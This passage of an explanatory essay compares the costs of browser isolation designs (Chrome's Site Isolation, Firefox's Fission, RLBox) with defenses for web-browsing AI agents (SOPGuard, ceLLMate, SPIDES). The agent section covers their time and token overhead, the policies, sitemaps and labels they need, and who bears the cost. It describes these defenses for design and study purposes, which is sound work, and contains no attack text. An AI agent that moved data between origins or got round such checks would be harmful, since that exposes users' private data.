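With these measures, pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Without the spare process, the delay would have been 5.1% at the 25th percentile. Going back or forward slowed down more, because the browser often has the page stored already, so there is no network wait to hide the delay. It took 28.3% (50 milliseconds) longer at the 25th percentile and 6.8% longer at the 99th. Without the spare process, the increases would have been 40.7% and 12.5%.

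The spare process itself uses memory, so Chrome doesn't keep one on computers that are short of it. Scrolling also became slower, by 1.3% at the median with a mouse and 2.6% on a touchscreen. But Site Isolation let Chrome drop its compiler protections against Spectre, which removed their overhead.

### Why single-page tests overstated the cost

Reis and colleagues also loaded 11 popular pages, each with nothing else open in the browser. The worst case was wowprogress.com, a gaming site that needed 10 renderers and used 89% more memory with Site Isolation.

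The percentage increase in memory depends on how much memory a page already uses, as well as on the number of processes. Amazon's page and one from the airline-seating site SeatGuru each needed five renderers, but memory rose by 5% for Amazon and 31% for SeatGuru. Amazon's page used more memory to begin with, so the fixed memory overhead of the extra processes was a smaller share of the total.

These tests overstated the extra memory use for most users. The median user had four tabs open, so frames in different tabs could share processes, and pages with as many frames as the gaming site may be a small part of anyone's browsing. The tests were also too favourable to Site Isolation on loading speed. Most pages appeared faster with it, partly because the researchers replayed recorded network traffic. This made process startup a larger share of the loading time, and the spare process removed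 much of that startup time.

Conditions on phones are closer to those in the single-page test because phone operating systems discard background processes to save memory, which leaves fewer existing processes for new frames to share. This helps explain why Chrome isolates only some sites on most Android phones.

### A release in three stages

Google didn't wait for the whole design to be ready. It released Site Isolation in three stages:

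1. Chrome first separated extension pages from any web content inside them, which Google announced in May 2017. This affected about 1% of page loads and kept hostile pages out of processes with an extension's rights.
2. In December 2017, Google announced a setting that let company administrators isolate sites of their choice. Their users sent in at least 24 early bug reports.
3. In mid-2018, Chrome began isolating every site for all desktop users.

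At each stage, volunteers tried the feature first. Google then turned it on for a small share of users and compared their browsers' speed and stability with everyone else's. The first two stages also gave some users protection that would have been useful even if the full version had proved too slow.

### What compatibility cost

Google received around 20 reports of bugs in the new code after the full release of Site Isolation. It fixed most of them, and none was serious enough for Google to turn the feature off.

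A few sites needed changes. Some pages resized a frame and immediately sent it a message, expecting the frame to have its new size when the message arrived. Once the page and frame were in different processes, the message could arrive before the resize. Web standards had never required the old order, so Google kept the new behaviour and published advice for affected developers.

Cross-Origin Read Blocking could have broken far more pages if it had relied on each file's declared type without also checking the contents. Chrome kept old sites working partly by accepting weaker protection. The content check lets through files whose type it can't confirm, and Site Isolation separates sites instead of origins.

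### Firefox's two transitions

Firefox reached the same design in two projects. The first, Electrolysis, moved web pages out of the process that ran the browser's interface. Firefox adopted it in 2016, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firefox’s ‘Project Fission’ Will Protect You against Future Spectre Attacks*.

That separation caused trouble for Firefox's old add-ons, many of which relied on direct access to both the interface and the page. In November 2017, Firefox 57 dropped support for them in favour of a more restricted kind, much like Chrome's extensions, and users lost any add-on whose developer didn't rewrite it. Electrolysis was only one of the reasons for the change.

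Under Electrolysis, different sites could share a process. According to Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox's new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021), Firefox still used only eight processes for ordinary web content in April 2021, so a bank's page and an attacker's page could end up in the same process even if they were in separate tabs.

The second project, Fission, fixed this. The Hacker News (2021) dates its start to April 2018, shortly after Spectre became public. Mozilla could follow Chrome's example, but changing Firefox still required work from nearly every Firefox engineering team, according to gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission*. The first milestone, planned for February 2019, included support for loading a frame in a different process from its page. In May 2021, Mozilla was still testing Fission on some users of its preview versions. Desktop Firefox isolated every site by December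 2021, more than three and a half years after the project began.

### Separation inside one process

Site Isolation leaves images, audio and video from other sites in the renderer, where decoding libraries with a long history of exploitable bugs process them. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) found that 93% of the 500 most popular sites loaded media from another origin. They built RLBox to contain the decoding libraries.

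The usual solution would be to run each library in its own process, but this uses more memory and requires developers to rewrite the surrounding code to wait for replies. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) says that nobody would seriously consider moving something like Firefox's XML parser into its own process.

RLBox can instead keep the library in the renderer's process. The compiler adds checks that confine the library to its own region of memory and stop it from jumping to other parts of the program. The renderer still must not trust what the library returns. For example, an image decoder may return the number of bytes the renderer should skip. An attacker who controls the decoder could return a false number and make the renderer read or write in the wrong place. RLBox marks such values as tainted, and the compiler rejects code that uses one unsafely until a developer adds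 a check.

Narayan and colleagues tested RLBox on six libraries, both inside the renderer's process and in separate processes.

| Where the libraries ran | Extra page-load time | Extra peak memory | Time for an empty call to a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the renderer's process | 3% | 25% | 0.22 microseconds |
| In separate processes | 13% | 18% | 0.47 or 7.4 microseconds, depending on how the processes wait |

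An ordinary call takes about 0.02 microseconds. A decoder may exchange many calls with the renderer for one image, so small delays add up. Using separate processes without tuning how they waited for each other raised page-load time by 167%. The extra memory use was temporary because Firefox could discard a sandbox after decoding the file.

Adapting a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. The hardest part was writing the 35 checks on returned values. Each was only a few lines long, but a developer had to know which values were valid. The compiler could detect a missing check but could not verify that a check was correct.

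RLBox first shipped in 2020, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac, to isolate a library for an uncommon type of font. The library's code ran 85% slower, but Narayan and colleagues say users wouldn't notice, because network delays and media affect page loading much more. Peak memory rose by 0.68%. Firefox 95 extended RLBox to all the platforms Mozilla supported, and by Firefox 96 it covered five components, including the XML parser.

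Some code isn't suitable for RLBox because it shares too much memory with the rest of the browser or is too sensitive to slowdowns. Containing the JavaScript engine would achieve little, because an attacker who controls the engine could still run any script on the page, which is enough to take over the user's account there.

### Extra time and tokens for agents

Agent designers have published less about overhead, and their figures come from test tasks rather than from ordinary users, as Google's do. The available results suggest that checking an agent's actions adds fairly little overhead, while adding a second model can add a lot.

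Wang and colleagues found that SOPGuard, which checks whether text is about to move between origins, made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The average increases ranged from about 1.2 to 4.6 seconds, on tasks that took roughly half a minute to three and a half minutes. A user who spends ten seconds on one approval request would delay a task more than these checks did.

ceLLMate checks web requests against policies and added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken in its developers' tests. Meng and colleagues also slow down an agent's rapid actions, so that the total on a shop's page can update before ceLLMate checks a price limit.

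SPIDES roughly doubled model costs. Zverev and colleagues estimate that an average task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent. At 20 such tasks a day, the highest daily cost would rise from about $13 to $28. These estimates include the cost of the quarantined model and use September 2026 prices.

The estimates use the full price for all input tokens, which made up most of the tokens with every design. Providers often charge less for text they have processed recently, and an agent resends most of its prompt at every step, so actual bills could be lower for both agents. The ratio between the two bills might also change, depending on how much of each agent's input qualified for the discount.

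How a design lets the agent ask about hidden text also affects how many model calls and tokens a task takes. Agents called the quarantined model an average of 8 to 34 times per task with content masking, depending on the main model, and one to three times with SPIDES. Because masking accepts only narrow answers, an agent may need many questions to learn what the quarantined model in SPIDES could report in one sentence. Masking used the most tokens with three of the five models, and SPIDES used the most with the other two.

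### Labels and maps

Some agent designs also need work from website operators. Meng and colleagues compare writing an agent sitemap for ceLLMate to documenting a programming interface. They could start GitLab's sitemap from the site's own code, which already linked each address to the function that handled it. An operator with less orderly code would have more to work out.

The sitemap also needs maintenance. A new feature may add a request, and a redesign may move the total price to a different part of the page, where ceLLMate would no longer find it. Meng and colleagues suggest giving such elements names that stay the same through a redesign.

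SPIDES requires labels on the pages. An operator can label a whole block of reviews at once, but someone still has to decide who may read each kind of private data and check that new parts of the page are labeled correctly. Software could write the labels, but Zverev and colleagues warn that it may make mistakes.

Separation also creates work for the agent's developer. SPIDES uses Playwright to give the model a text version of each page, and Playwright sometimes merges several elements into one. Copying the labels across directly could therefore have mislabeled some text, so Zverev and colleagues changed Playwright to track the label of every piece of text through the conversion.

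### Who pays

The table compares who bears the main costs of each design.

| Design | Browser or agent developers | Site operators | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site Isolation | Five years of work on Chrome | Fixes to a few pages | 9–13% more memory |
| RLBox | About two days per library | Nothing | 3% slower page loads inside the renderer's process |
| SOPGuard | Origin tracking and checks on text | Nothing | 2–6% longer tasks and occasional approvals |
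| ceLLMate | A browser extension | A list of requests, and usually policies | 7–15% longer tasks and a confirmation at the start |
| SPIDES | Changes to Playwright and label tracking | Labels on page elements | About twice the model cost and more approvals than SOPGuard |

Browser makers took on most of the work of separation so that existing sites would not have to change. Reis and colleagues considered asking sites to correct their file labels or mark sensitive files, but many files would have stayed unprotected until the sites' operators acted, so they made the basic protection automatic. Chrome's developers could do this because the browser could already identify a page's site from its address.

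SOPGuard relies on the same information, so it also works without help from sites. SPIDES requires information that isn't in the address, namely which text on a page the shop vouches for and who may read the rest. If site operators don't supply it, the agent's developer has to infer it, which takes more engineering and can produce wrong labels.

Meng and colleagues expect operators to cooperate out of a desire to protect their users. That incentive may be weak at first, because labels protect nobody until agents can use them, and an agent that depends on labels is of little use while few sites have them. A large bank may still decide the work is worthwhile, but a small shop has less to gain and may have no security staff.

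Operators may not have to do all the work. ceLLMate also accepts policies from company administrators and from trusted volunteers, like those who maintain filter lists for ad blockers. A company could write policies for the few sites its employees' agents use most, although it would have to update them whenever those sites changed.
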